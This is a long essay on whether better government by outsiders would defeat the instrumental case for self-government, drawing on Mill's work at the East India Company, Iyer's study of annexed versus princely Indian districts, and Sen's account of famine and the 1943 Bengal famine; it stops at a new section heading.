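# Would better government by outsiders defeat the case for self-government?

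## The instrumental argument for self-government and the objection from competence

Self-government is a people's final control over the institutions that rule it. A people lacks it when ruled by an outsider, meaning a ruler that does not belong to that people and that the people cannot remove. Foreign states, trading companies and international bodies have all ruled in this way. The Charter of the United Nations affirms the self-determination of peoples, and most people regard the end of the European empires as a moral triumph. Yet the principle has proved hard to justify, as the political theorist Anna Stilz noted in *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015).

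Some defences of self-government are instrumental, meaning they rest on the results it produces. Others appeal to non-instrumental reasons, which would hold even if another ruler produced better results. Philosophers make the same distinction in debates about democracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, one can judge a decision-making method by its outcomes or by values inherent in the method.

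### The argument in steps

One old instrumental argument holds that foreigners govern badly because they know too little about the people they rule and have too little reason to serve them. It runs as follows:

1. A government ought to serve the people it governs.
2. Outsiders know less than the governed about local conditions, needs and wishes (the knowledge premise).
3. Outsiders have weaker reasons than home rulers to serve the governed (the incentive premise).
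4. A ruler that knows less and has weaker reasons to serve will govern worse.
5. So peoples should govern themselves.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known support for both premises in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He wrote that a native of average practical ability knows the country's customs and social relations almost by instinct, whereas a foreigner has to learn them slowly and depends on local informants for most of the detail, without knowing which to trust.

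The knowledge premise covers knowledge of both facts and wishes. Some facts, such as who farms a field or which well has run dry, exist whether or not anybody asks about them, and a better survey can find them. Wishes are less settled. People may form some of them only by arguing with one another, and it is less clear how a survey would find a wish that nobody has formed yet. The American philosopher John Dewey held that public discussion uncovers social needs, so even experts who know the best remedy depend on the public to tell them where the trouble lies.

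The incentive premise can hold even when outsiders have good intentions. Mill's example was Britain, where working men then had no direct share in government. He thought Parliament meant well by them, even to the point of lavishness. Yet he doubted that even one leading member of either House saw any reason on the workers' side in strikes, because nobody there looked at strikes as a labourer would. Parliament was not accountable to these men, who had no power to question, punish or remove their rulers. The two premises overlap here, since the members' ignorance came partly from having no pressing reason to ask. Mill thought the problem was worse with foreign rulers, because they answer instead to the public of their own country.

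### The objection from competence

According to the objection from competence, if some outsider would govern better, the instrumental argument supports the outsider's rule. Those who raise the objection accept step 1 but deny step 2 or step 3 (or both) in the case at hand, so step 5 does not follow. Denying one premise can be enough, because a foreign administration that knows far more than the home government but cares slightly less may still leave people better off.

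The American sociologist Michael Hechter, quoted in Quillette's *Colonialism and Its Discontents* (2023), puts the objection briefly: "Good alien government may be better than bad native government". This is a modest claim because it compares good outsiders with a bad home government, and a defender of self-government could accept it and concede little. The version that is harder to answer compares good outsiders with a decent home government, or with the best government the people could manage for themselves.

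Colonial powers made claims of this kind about themselves. Mill had doubts about foreign rule, but he also wrote that a good despot is a rare accident among native rulers, whereas a "more civilised" nation ought to be able to supply one constantly. According to Stilz, the United States claimed to occupy the Philippines for the well-being and happiness of the Philippine people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on colonialism describes a related argument, the "civilizing mission", which held that temporary tutelage would prepare "uncivilized" societies for liberal institutions and self-government. That argument makes foreign rule temporary, at least on paper, whereas the objection from competence supports rule by outsiders for as long as they govern better, even if that is forever.

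The record gives plenty of reason to distrust such claims. King Leopold of Belgium held the Congo as his private property from 1884 to 1908. Under his rule, officials took families hostage to make men collect rubber, and up to half the inhabitants died, according to a figure Stilz cites. Such a record is evidence for steps 2 and 3 and makes exceptions look unlikely, but it doesn't settle what would follow if somebody found one.

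### Skill and willingness

The two premises correspond roughly to two things that any good government needs, which James Madison described in *The Federalist 62* (1788) as fidelity to the happiness of the people and knowledge of how to achieve it. He was arguing for an American Senate, so he had home government in mind. He thought that most governments fell short in fidelity, while the American ones had paid too little attention to knowledge, and that their recent blunders came mostly from "the heads rather than the hearts" of those who made them.

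Knowledge of local life is only part of a ruler's skill. An outsider who is ignorant of village custom may still build better drains than anyone in the country, so the knowledge premise could be true even if the outsider were the more skilful ruler overall. Greater skill helps the governed only if the ruler is willing to serve them, and otherwise makes the ruler more dangerous. An official who knows exactly what each household harvests can use that knowledge to relieve it in a bad year or to tax it down to the last sack.

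Some writers have assumed that outside rulers are willing to govern well. The Spectator's *The Government of Colonies* (1933) called colonial government "alien despotism", but allowed that the despot might be benevolent and concluded that the doubt was about his knowledge, not his virtue. The magazine was relying on the Mandate System, under which the League of Nations expected colonial powers to rule in the interest of the native population. This assumption of goodwill seems generous. Stilz records that the commission overseeing the mandates did investigate and publicise abuses, but that it was often staffed by former colonial administrators. The governed could not appoint or dismiss its members.

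### What "governs better" can mean

An outsider might produce better average results, or better results by the people's own standards, or results that are secure over time. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for the others.

Governments are easiest to compare on average results, the kind found in statistics, such as incomes, deaths or years of schooling across a population. These averages can improve while part of the population becomes much worse off.

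The people's own standards may differ from the ones used in the statistics. In *Self-Determination for National Minorities* (2015), Alan Patten argues that people benefit, other things being equal, when political decisions fit their own values and traditions. His example is Scotland under Margaret Thatcher, when the great majority of Scottish members of Parliament sat in opposition. Supporters of a Scottish parliament complained that the British government systematically thwarted Scottish political values. Proof that its policies had raised average incomes would not have answered that complaint. But Patten notes that Scots who shared Thatcher's values got a better fit from London, so "the people's own standards" will usually mean the standards of most of them.

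Nothing in the argument so far rules out an outsider learning and applying those standards. The Spectator equated good government with self-government, but by self-government it meant only laws and an administration that suited local conditions. On that definition, a well-informed foreigner who ruled by local custom would be providing self-government, which makes the term meaningless. Who has final control is a separate question from whether the laws suit the people.

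Results are secure when they do not depend on the ruler's continued good will. A foreign governor might do better than any local rival for twenty years and still leave the governed with no means of stopping a bad successor. Mill had this in mind when he wrote that no intention of protecting others, however sincere, makes it safe to tie their hands. Self-government does not guarantee security either. Madison complained that each election in the American states replaced half of the representatives, and that laws changed so often that nobody could plan a business or a farm around them. The claim that a civilised nation could constantly supply good despots was also an argument that rule by outsiders could be secure.

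Judgements of the people who might replace the outsider are equally loose. Reviewing John Plamenatz's book on colonial rule, The Spectator (1960) credited him with asking whether the successor states of the British Empire were supposed to be capable of democratic government or merely of efficient government. A people could be capable of one but not the other.

### Reasons that do not rest on results

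A pure instrumentalist would choose between self-government and rule by outsiders only by comparing their results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Arneson argues that political power is power over other people and can be justified only by protecting those people's interests or rights, so the quality of outcomes must decide who holds it. Arneson was writing about democracy, but his reasoning applies equally to foreign rulers.

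On Allen Buchanan's instrumental theory of self-determination, a state may rule a population if it does a credible job of protecting basic human rights by means that respect them. Peoples acquire a claim to self-determination as a remedy against serious and persistent injustice. Stilz objects that a reformed colonial regime could pass this test, which would leave its subjects with no complaint, although most people think they would have one. She argues that the theory treats citizens as "takers", who receive good or bad institutions, when they are also "makers", with an interest in deciding together how to order their common life. A committed instrumentalist can reply that benevolent colonialism is not wrong, and Stilz admits that her argument addresses people who already think it is.

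Other non-instrumental reasons appeal to liberty or to equality. If each person ought to be master of their own life, then perhaps a group ought to be master of its common affairs and free to make some bad decisions. A familiar difficulty is that an outvoted minority lives under decisions it did not choose, no matter who outvotes it. The argument from equality is that people ought to relate as equals, and a ruling group that holds all the coercive power has a superior status even when it uses that power well.

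The developmental argument does not fit neatly into either kind. On this argument, taking part in government improves people's abilities and character, and being ruled by others stunts them. This is an instrumental argument because it concerns results. But an outsider cannot produce this result merely by making better decisions, because the benefit comes from people making decisions themselves.

### Self-government and democracy

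Democracy is equal political power among the members of a people. It often accompanies self-government, and many arguments for one also support the other, but a people can have one without the other.

Uganda under Idi Amin was independent of outside rule but governed by a native dictator. Patten observes that other states deferred to tyrannies of this kind in the name of self-determination. Ugandans had no democracy, and it is doubtful that they had self-government either, because they had no regular means of replacing their ruler or institutions. A people that freely keeps a king, and could dismiss him, would be a better example of self-government without democracy. Some philosophers accept that possibility and hold that a community may exercise its right of self-determination by choosing undemocratic institutions.

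Ireland, by contrast, elected its own members to the British House of Commons from 1801 until 1922, and in the 1950s France gave full citizenship and the vote to all adults in Algeria. Stilz uses both cases to show that people can have votes and still lack control. The Irish and the Algerians could help elect the government of a larger state, but the rest of that state's voters outnumbered them, and they could not decide by themselves which institutions would rule them. Patten suspects that many observers would grant the inhabitants of New Caledonia, a present-day French territory in the Pacific, a right to choose their political status, even if France governs them democratically.

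These cases complicate the evidence for the instrumental argument. Mill's remarks on Parliament and the working man support giving votes to people who lack them, which a foreign state could do without leaving. Comparing colonial rule with a native dictatorship likewise tests the effects of independence, but shows little about what a people would have achieved if it had controlled its own institutions.

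### What AI could change

AI systems might do much of the work that Mill thought foreigners would find hard. A foreign administration could use AI to read petitions and land records in every local language, and to check informants' claims against satellite images or phone records. Mill believed that ruling a foreign country even tolerably required very superior ability at the top and a high average below. Software could give every district office much the same competence. Administrators could also forecast who would lose from a tax before collecting it.

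AI could also help an outsider persuade residents by explaining a policy to each of them and answering their objections. This might help residents, but persuasion can raise approval without improving anything. Once a ruler can produce approval at will, approval is no longer good evidence that the ruler meets the people's own standards.

All this bears mainly on step 2. AI does not by itself determine whose interests the outsider pursues. An outsider who can predict a crop failure in time to send grain can also use the prediction to buy grain while it is cheap. The outsider might bind itself to serve the governed, by treaty or through the design of the system, but how well this protects them depends a good deal on who can change either.

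### Cases that separate the premises

No single case can settle the argument, because real governments differ in too many ways at once, but some cases come close to isolating one part of it. Mill argued from the example of British rule in India through the East India Company, which illustrates both premises together. Famines in Bengal, independent India and Somalia help to separate knowing about a disaster from having a reason to act on it, and Amartya Sen's claim about democracy and famine applies here. Togo's own government used machine learning to choose who received cash payments, so that case tests how far a machine can replace local knowledge when the ruler is not foreign.

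The Chinese Maritime Customs Service employed skilled foreigners under a Chinese government, so it is an example of foreign administration without foreign rule. The case of Bosnia's High Representative, an international official with power over elected ones, tests how much of the incentive premise still holds when an outsider does not govern for profit.

Two thought experiments go further than history can. Mill, responding to the old saying that a good despot would make despotism the best form of government, imagined a ruler of superhuman ability and asked what such rule would do to the people under it. Stilz imagines France annexing Libya, governing it justly and giving Libyans equal votes. The only objections left are those that do not depend on bad results or exclusion from the vote. A foreign power with far more capable AI combines features of both cases, since its skill is beyond dispute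 but whether it would use that skill for the governed is still an open question.

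## The East India Company and Mill's case against government by foreigners

Mill's case against government by foreigners came out of his work for the East India Company, a British trading company that had become a government. The Company began taking territory in India in 1757, and by the mid-nineteenth century Britain controlled the whole subcontinent. The Company governed much of it directly and supervised Indian princes in the rest.

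### The Company and Mill's career in it

*Mill on India* (Moir, 1990) explains that two groups in Britain had a say over the Company. Its larger shareholders elected twenty-four directors, who managed it from London. The British government supervised the directors through a Board of Control, which saw every letter from India and could alter the replies. The Company lost its monopoly on trade with India in 1813, and in 1833 Parliament ended the rest of its commerce, which left it with little to do except govern.

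Mill joined the Company in 1823, at seventeen, as a clerk under his father. He stayed for thirty-five years and ended as head of the office that drafted the Company's instructions to India. Moir counts 1,713 despatches that Mill drafted, most of them about relations with the Indian princes. He worked in London from ten to four, which left him time to write *A System of Logic* on Company stationery.

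In 1852, Mill told a parliamentary committee that the Company's London office could reverse very few acts of the government in India once officials there had carried them out. The office could stop corrupt payments and cancel bad appointments, but mostly it commented on past decisions in the hope of improving later ones.

Mill was not neutral about the Company. He defended it before Parliament, and in 1854 the directors raised his salary by £200, apparently for that work. In 1857 Indian soldiers in the British army mutinied. The Crown took over the government of India the following year, and Mill retired. His chapter on India, published in 1861, reads in places like a defence of the Company.

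### What foreigners do not know

In *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State*, chapter 18 of *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill divided Britain's large possessions into two classes. He thought colonies such as Canada and Australia were ready for representative government, and he was glad they had it. He thought India was a long way from ready, so he asked how Britain should rule it.

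Mill thought that the obvious choice, a minister for India who answered to Parliament, was about the worst arrangement possible. He argued that a free government answers to the people it governs, so one that ruled Indians but answered to the British would be a despotism, however many British voters supported it. Britain could offer India only a "choice of despotisms", and one controlled by people who knew nothing about Indians was likely to be among the worse ones.

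Mill thought that foreign rulers lack the almost instinctive knowledge natives have of their own country. They also cannot judge from their own feelings how a law will strike the people who live under it. Their informants are a poor sample because the population fears and dislikes the rulers, so few people approach them except to get something. The rulers also tend to take the most submissive people for the most trustworthy. A magistrate who listens to such people will hear that his policies are working. Consulting them more often will not correct him, because his power over them distorts their answers.

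Mill illustrated this with a popular demand in England for Bible lessons in Indian government schools. Its supporters wanted lessons only for pupils who chose them, or whose parents did, and Mill accepted that they meant to be fair. But he thought Hindu parents would never believe a government would pay people to teach Christianity unless it wanted converts. Since they also believed that a physical act alone could make a child lose its standing as a Hindu, they had good reason to keep their children away.

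Asking the parents would have uncovered most of this, so foreigners could cure this ignorance to some extent. Mill even offered his readers an easier way to understand the parents' fears, which was to remember that Irish Catholics refused to send their children to schools that might make them Protestants. Distrust of foreigners is a harder handicap to deal with, because better information would only partly remove it. A government that knew exactly what the parents feared could drop the lessons, but it could not easily make them believe its promises, and they might suspect its next policy too.

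Mill's confidence is odd, because his chapter is about how hard it is for foreigners to know what another people would believe. He had spent his career in a London office, yet he told his readers what no "Asiatic" people would ever believe.

### Whom foreign rulers answer to

Mill wrote that one people can keep another as a "human-cattle farm" but cannot directly govern it for that people's good, because the governing people will never give the work enough attention. He asked English readers to imagine how they would be governed if they knew and cared as little about England as they did about India.

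Public indifference might have been tolerable if it had left the officials alone, but the British were active in politics and occasionally interfered, often on behalf of English settlers in India. The settlers had friends at home and access to the newspapers, and Mill thought they needed restraint more than anyone else in India. When they campaigned against measures that protected Indians, the British habit of suspecting the government helped them, because the public saw them as private citizens resisting officials, and ministers generally found it safer to give way.

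Appeals to the British conscience went wrong in a similar way. According to Mill, the Indians who could reach the British public were people such as deposed tyrants and privileged landholders. Some landholders wanted the state to give up its claim to rent from their land, or resented any attempt to protect poorer people from their extortion. Such people easily found sympathisers in Parliament and the press, while the "silent myriads" found none.

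He concluded from these examples that responsibility to the governed is the greatest security for good government, whereas responsibility to somebody else "is as likely to produce evil as good". This goes further than the incentive premise, because Mill thought opinion in the ruling country could push officials into harm they would otherwise have avoided. He believed the Spanish government had sincerely tried to protect the native peoples of South America from Spanish colonists. He thought it might not have tried if it had answered directly to opinion in Spain, because Spaniards would have sided with their friends and relations. If he was right, making the ruling country more democratic could make it a worse ruler of other people.

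Mill allowed that answering to Parliament had one benefit for India. Officials had to defend their conduct in public, which was a useful restraint as long as a few listeners understood the subject. He gave examples but did not try to count how often this helped compared with how often settlers got their way.

### Each person as guardian of their own interests

Mill stated the more general principle behind all this in the third chapter of *Considerations*. Each person, he wrote, is "the only safe guardian of his own rights and interests", and those interests are secure only when the person can stand up for them and is in the habit of doing so.

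The principle requires only that rulers tend to overlook people who cannot make themselves heard, as Mill thought Parliament overlooked the working man. It does not require rulers to be selfish. Mill did not believe in universal selfishness, and remarked that if people ever stopped preferring themselves and those close to them, communism would at once become practicable.

Mill's historical evidence was that the Greek cities had done better than the provinces of the Persian empire, and that Switzerland, Holland and England had done better than Austria or pre-revolutionary France. This evidence is weak because these places also differed in trade, geography and much else. Mill also admitted that the free states had given freedom to only part of their people.

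The self-protection principle is harder for a competent outsider to answer than the points about ignorance because it concerns power. Even people whom foreigners govern well have no remedy if the good government stops. If the word "only" in the principle is read strictly, no arrangement among the rulers could make up for this, but Mill did not read it so strictly when he turned to India.

### A permanent body of trained officials

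Mill thought the British people could not govern India well themselves, so their duty was to give it good rulers. They should hand the work to a fairly permanent body between the British government and India, and keep only a veto and the right to inspect its work. He believed Britain had found such a body by accident in the East India Company and then foolishly destroyed it.

Part of the plan was meant to ensure that officials knew India. They would go out young, begin at the bottom and rise only as they proved fit, so those at the top would have spent their working lives on the country, whereas a British cabinet minister would rarely stay in office long enough to take an intelligent interest in it. Recruits would enter by competitive examination, so they would be less likely to have personal ties to the people handing out posts. Only the Viceroy, the head of the government in India, would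 come from outside the service, because a newcomer would have few friends in it to favour.

The rest of the plan dealt with incentives. Mill wrote that a delegated body has a duty only to the governed and only their interests to consider. He said its power to profit from misgovernment could be made very small, as it had been under the Company's last constitution. Its members would keep their posts when a ministry fell in London, and their reputations would depend on how India fared. They would also argue India's case whenever ministers or Parliament gave in to some interest at home.

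Mill did not oversell this. Real good government was incompatible with foreign rule, he wrote, and Britain had only "a choice of imperfections".

Even so, Mill concedes a great deal in proposing this remedy. If training can teach foreigners much of what natives know, and rules about pay and tenure can tie their ambitions to the welfare of the governed, then both premises are matters of degree, and how far foreigners fall short depends on how their institutions are designed. A well-designed foreign administration might do better than a bad native government, and nothing in chapter 18 rules out its doing better than a decent one.

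The plan gave Indians no power over the body that governed them. That body had a duty to Indians but was not accountable to them, and they could not remove officials who turned out badly. The Company's directors answered to shareholders and to the Board of Control, both in Britain, so on Mill's own principle they were responsible to somebody other than the people they governed. He relied on the directors having little to gain from bad government, and on professional pride. Mill came close to admitting the weakness when he insisted that in a country like India everything depended on the personal qualities of the officials. He also noted that under the Company promotion had come sooner or later to nearly everyone, "to the least as well as to the most competent".

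### Despotism over peoples Mill called barbarous

Mill did not conclude that the British should leave India. He held that foreign despotism over peoples he called barbarous or semi-barbarous was as legitimate as any other government if it did most to help them towards what he regarded as a higher civilisation. He called foreign rulers who did not even aim at improvement "selfish usurpers". In *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, he wrote that "barbarians have no rights as a nation", except a right to treatment that would fit them to become one as early as possible.

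So Mill himself accepted the objection from competence for many of the peoples who were under foreign rule in his time.

This is not a formal contradiction. The self-protection principle applies to people who are able and disposed to stand up for their interests, and Mill thought some peoples were not. He held that representative government works only if a people wants it, will defend it and can do what it requires of them. Where a people could not meet these conditions, he compared foreign despotism with native despotism. Foreign rulers might have every defect he describes in chapter 18 and still govern better than a native despot.

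The difficulty is deciding which peoples this covers. Mill said foreigners could not judge how things appeared to a subject people, yet he let foreigners judge whether that people was fit to govern itself. They also had something to gain from finding it unfit. If ignorance and interest make foreigners unreliable about schools and rents, it is hard to see why they would be reliable about a people's fitness for self-government. Chapter 18 contains no test for when India would be ready to govern itself, and it gives nobody outside Britain a part in the decision.

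Some of Mill's examples also count against his verdict on India. Hindu parents who kept their children away from Christian lessons would have been standing up for their interests. The landholders who sought allies in Parliament were doing the same, though he disliked their cause. He thought India's poor were silent because they had no way to reach the public that ruled them. British workers were in a similar position, and in their case he took it as a reason to give them a share of power.

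It is also unclear how Indians would have learnt to govern under Mill's plan. He wanted Britain to open every office in the empire to the inhabitants of colonies like Canada, because he thought a whole community feels insulted when even one member is shut out. But the Indian service he described consisted of men sent out from Britain.

Mill's criticisms of foreign rulers do not depend on his category of barbarous peoples, so a reader can reject the category and keep the criticisms. British rule in India then needs another justification, and the obvious one to consider is its results.

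### A natural experiment in annexation

The economist Lakshmi Iyer (2010) measured some of those results in *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* by comparing districts that the British had ruled directly with districts that Indian princes had ruled. The princely states held about 23 per cent of the population in 1911. The British controlled their defence and foreign policy but left most internal matters to the princes. After independence in 1947, India brought all these territories under a single system of law and administration, so later differences between them might be a legacy of their former rulers.

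A simple comparison would be misleading, because the British had taken land with more rain and less barren rock. Formerly British districts had more irrigation and higher crop yields in the decades after independence, but the quality of the land could explain that.

Iyer got round this problem by using an unusual rule, the Doctrine of Lapse. Under this policy, Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general from 1848 to 1856, refused to recognise the adopted heirs of Indian rulers and claimed the states of those who died without a natural heir. In the dozen years before he arrived, fifteen rulers had died without natural heirs, and the British had annexed only one of their states on that ground. The Crown abandoned the policy after it took over in 1858. For a few years, then, a state's fate depended partly on whether its ruler died without a natural heir, which probably had little to do with its soil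 or its people.

Eight rulers in her data died without a natural heir under Dalhousie. The British annexed four of their states, covering sixteen modern districts, and the other four escaped annexation for reasons outside Dalhousie's control. He also annexed three of the remaining 65 states, one by conquest, one for unpaid debts and one for alleged misrule.

The method (economists call it an instrumental variable) uses the deaths as a stand-in for a random draw. Allowing for geography, a death of this kind raised the chance that a district came under British rule by about 67 percentage points. In the censuses of 1981 and 1991, the share of villages with a road was 13.4 percentage points lower in districts with such a death. If the deaths affected roads only by bringing in the British, then the effect of British rule is the difference in roads divided by the difference in the chance of British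 rule:

−13.4 ÷ 0.67 = −20 percentage points

The table gives the results for each type of facility, averaged over the two censuses, next to a plain comparison that adjusts only for geography. Gaps are in percentage points, and a minus sign means that formerly British districts had less. Asterisks mark statistically significant gaps at the 5 per cent level.

| Villages with | Average share | Gap in plain comparison | Gap estimated from the deaths |
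| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary school | 77.2% | −1.6 | −1.1 |
| Middle school | 24.9% | −4.6 | −9.1* |
| High school | 12.6% | −6.8 | −6.5 |
| Primary health centre | 4.2% | −2.4 | −3.1* |
| Primary health subcentre | 7.5% | −0.2 | −5.3* |
| Canal | 4.8% | −1.0 | −4.3 |
| Road | 43.4% | +4.3 | −19.8* |

Formerly British districts had 37 per cent fewer villages with a middle school and 70 per cent fewer with a health subcentre. These are large gaps for facilities that were already scarce. In 1991 these districts had about 27 more infant deaths per thousand births, when the average was 80.

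Iyer found no significant difference between the two kinds of district in primary schools, high schools, canals, literacy after independence, election turnout or most measures of farming. The British advantage in irrigation and crop yields was no longer significant once she used the deaths to allow for selective annexation. The districts may still have differed, because her estimate for total crop yields is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable gap in either direction.

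Some of the gaps go back to colonial times. In 1911, when only about 5 per cent of the population could read and write, literacy was about 3 percentage points lower in the British areas than in the princely states. A few princes had started expanding education early. Travancore announced free primary education in 1817, and Baroda made primary schooling compulsory in 1892, while the British passed a similar law in the nearby Central Provinces only in 1920. Excluding Mysore and Travancore, arguably the best providers, from the analysis did not overturn the results.

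The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The estimate depends on a small number of royal deaths, and when Iyer compared districts only within the same modern Indian state, the gap associated with those deaths across all facilities fell from 5.1 points to 1.3. As a check, she looked at districts whose rulers died without natural heirs between 1858 and 1884, when the British no longer annexed such states. Those districts did not have significantly fewer facilities overall, which suggests that annexation was responsible for the main result. They did have significantly fewer primary schools, but the main result does not depend on primary schools. The method also leaves out every territory the British took before 1848, including Bengal, where the Company had ruled longest.

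The gaps did not last. Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, repeated the analysis with newer censuses and found no statistically significant difference in schools, health centres or roads by 2001. The estimated gap in middle schools was still 8 points in 2001, close to its 1991 level, but the margin of error was wider. By 2011 it was under 1 point, and the gap in roads had also disappeared. Iyer and Weir credit the independent Indian state's programmes for equal access, such as a 1970s plan to put a primary school within a mile of every village.

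Results on other measures are mixed. Researchers writing for the Cato Institute (2021) used the brightness of lights at night to measure economic activity, and found that after 1991 formerly British areas grew about 2 per cent a year more slowly. But Iyer and Weir list studies in which those areas did better on private investment, the position of women and equality between castes. The case against British officials is therefore strongest on schools, clinics and roads in the twentieth century, and does not cover everything a government might do for people.

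### Foreign officials and native princes

Iyer compared two kinds of unelected ruler, the British and hereditary princes who were themselves under British authority. As she points out, her study cannot show what India would have been like without colonial rule. It also does not compare despotism with democracy, because neither group of Indians had self-government. The famines in Bengal and in independent India are better evidence of what elections add.

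It also doesn't test Mill's remedy, because the Crown governed these districts for nearly the whole period, under the kind of arrangement Mill had warned against. The British had annexed them at most ten years before the Company lost power. By 1936 the service had little of the permanence he wanted, at least in its local posts. Two-thirds of district officers in British India had held their current post for less than a year. Promotion went by seniority, and the usual penalty for doing badly was a transfer to another district. A defender of Mill could say that his design would have done better, but a critic could reply that foreign rulers had no pressing reason to maintain it and that Indians had no means of making them.

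The princes had different incentives. An average princely state had four or five rulers between 1858 and 1947, while British India had twenty-four governors-general, so a prince was more likely to still be in power when a new school or road brought benefits. He also risked losing his throne, because the British claimed the right to intervene against serious abuses that threatened disorder. They deposed a ruler in 21 of the 71 states in the study, usually replacing him with a relative. Iyer found that these states later had no significant advantage over the British districts. Most of the princely states' lead came from those where no ruler had been deposed.

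She takes this as a sign that the threat of deposition helped keep princes in line, though the evidence is only suggestive. Every prince faced the threat, so there is no comparison group that didn't. The deposed princes may simply have been the worst rulers.

In some districts of British India, the British left landlords to collect the land revenue, and landlords could lose their position only by failing to pay the state what they owed. They were closer to village life than any British official, but they faced no penalty for governing badly, and their districts later had fewer public facilities than British districts where cultivators paid the state directly. Where cultivators paid directly, Iyer found no significant difference between British and princely rule. The landlords' local knowledge does not seem to have been enough, because they had little reason to use it for others.

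The princes are a partial exception to Mill's principle about responsibility to somebody else. They answered to a foreign power, and this seems to have done their subjects some good. But the British acted mainly when misrule was bad enough to provoke widespread protest, so a prince who wanted to keep his throne had to consider how much his subjects would tolerate. Their anger had some influence on who ruled them, but only once it threatened public order, and the British chose the successor.

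## Famines in Bengal, independent India and Somalia: what elections add to information

Under the British, Indians could influence who ruled them mainly by causing enough disorder to worry their rulers. Elections would have given them a more regular way to punish a bad government. The best-known evidence that elections protect people comes from the study of famine.

The Indian economist Amartya Sen (1996), in *Freedom Favors Development*, claimed that no democracy with a fairly free press has ever had a substantial famine. He found famines in ancient kingdoms, colonies, modern dictatorships and newly independent one-party states, but none in an independent country that held regular elections, allowed opposition parties and let newspapers criticise the government.

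Ireland had a famine in the 1840s even though it had members in the British Parliament and Britain had a free press. *Democracy as a Universal Value* (Sen 1999) lists Ireland with British India as places that had famines under "alien rule". Sen's claim is about independent democracies, so it does not show by itself whether self-government or democracy prevents famines.

### Information and incentives

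Sen gives two reasons why democracies should be better at preventing famines. First, newspapers and opposition politicians notice crop failures and unemployment early, and they publicise facts that a government might prefer to hide. Second, elections give the government a reason to act. Famines do not kill rulers, so a ruler who faces no election or public criticism may lose nothing when a million people starve.

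Both reasons depend on famines being fairly easy to stop. Sen thinks they are, because a famine rarely affects more than 5 or 10 per cent of a population. A government can save most of the victims by giving them food, or by paying them for public work so that they can buy it. The blogger Daniel (2005), in *Sen on famines and democracy*, roughly estimated the cost. The poorest tenth of a country may consume only about 3 per cent of national income. A famine reduces their consumption but not to zero, so restoring it might take half of that, or 1.5 per cent of national income. Nearly any government could find this much if it knew about the famine and wanted to stop it.

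Sen's two reasons resemble the knowledge and incentive premises, but his reasons concern whether rulers answer to the governed. A native ruler, like a foreign one, may fail to do so.

### Bengal in 1943

The last great famine of British India was in Bengal. Sen estimates that between 2 and 3 million people died. The official inquiry estimated about 1.5 million, and Newsinger, in *The Famished Raj*, suggests perhaps 5 million.

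The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda (2010) shows in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* how much the war contributed to the famine in Bengal. Japan captured Rangoon in March 1942 and cut off imports of Burmese rice, which were a small part of Bengal's food supply. Fearing an invasion, British officials removed rice from coastal districts and seized or destroyed boats that could carry ten or more people, which hurt fishermen and boatmen badly. A cyclone struck the district of Midnapur in October. Officials also favoured Calcutta, whose factories made more than half of India's war supplies, and in December they seized rice from mills and warehouses in and around the city for workers they considered essential.

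In Calcutta, rice cost 10 rupees a maund (about 37 kilograms) in November 1942 and twice as much five months later. By mid-October 1943 it cost 50 to 60 rupees in Mymensingh, in the east, and it later reached 80 in some places. Labourers and small farmers whose crops had failed could not afford it. Hundreds of thousands of cultivators sold land, some families sold girls and women, and starving people walked to the cities.

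Bengal had ministers who answered to an elected assembly, but the British controlled the war effort, shipping and the central government in Delhi. In January 1943 the Viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, wrote that he had told Bengal's first minister, Fazlul Huq, to produce more rice for Ceylon "even if Bengal itself went short". Colonial officials distrusted Huq, and in March they connived in the fall of his coalition.

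### What the rulers knew

Censorship explains some of the delay. News of the cyclone took nearly two weeks to reach a senior minister in Bengal's government, and officials hid the scale of the damage until January because the details might have helped the Japanese. The government closed or censored newspapers that supported the nationalist Quit India movement. It left the British-owned *Statesman* alone but, the journalist Amit Roy recounts, appealed to its patriotism. For months the paper repeated the official view that hoarders were to blame. Its editor, Ian Stephens, then found a loophole in the censorship rules. On 22 August 1943, according to Stranger's Guide's *Stories from the Bengal Famine*, he published photographs of starving people on the streets of Calcutta.

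Senior officials had received warnings long before that. Ó Gráda reports that in early December 1942 the food department in Delhi warned London of a coming crisis. By March a few officials in Bengal were predicting famine. Linlithgow dismissed such fears until July, when he began to demand imports urgently. On 31 July the war cabinet in London decided that the real problem was hoarding. It offered at most 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which was to wait in Colombo for instructions, and 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley. On 24 September it refused to divert ships to carry grain to India before the next harvest.

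Leo Amery, the British minister for India, had argued for sending food, using reasons that might move a British cabinet in wartime. He told his colleagues that famine would damage India as a base for the war, interfere with troop movements and lower the soldiers' morale. In his diary he wrote that, as far as the war was concerned, Churchill might be right that "the starvation of anyhow under-fed Bengalis is less serious than sturdy Greeks". Amery thought Churchill's view ignored the British public's sense of responsibility for the empire, but the public had hardly heard of the famine. The *Statesman* complained on 5 October that censorship had kept news of it from British readers until about two weeks earlier.

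According to Sen's memoir, which Roy quotes, the *Statesman*'s editorials led within weeks to the first official relief of the famine. This seems slightly overstated, since Ó Gráda records small relief works near Dacca in March and a government shop in Calcutta that sold cheap rice to the very poor from July. But the relief before August was tiny compared with the need, so Sen may still be right that publicity produced the first serious effort.

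It is harder to say what an Indian government would have done in London's place. It would not have owned the British merchant fleet, and ships were scarce everywhere in 1943. But it might have refused to send rice to Ceylon, or decided that feeding Bengal mattered more than supplying Calcutta's factories. The people who made these decisions did not have to face Bengali voters.

Bengal's elected ministers did not do well either. H. S. Suhrawardy, who took charge of food supplies in the spring, insisted for months that the province had enough. Delhi and London pressed him to say so, and he thought talk of shortage would cause panic. The opposition attacked his figures and in July demanded that he declare a famine. Sen would expect this of an opposition, but Suhrawardy had no ships and could not make other provinces sell him grain. Delhi planned for Bengal to receive 370,000 tons of rice from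 the rest of India over a year, but only 44,000 tons arrived in the first seven months. When Suhrawardy told a conference in Delhi that Bengal was in the grip of a very great famine, delegates from other provinces applauded a speaker who blamed hoarding. These delegates were Indian or represented Indian provinces, but they were not accountable to Bengalis.

### The dispute over the rice supply

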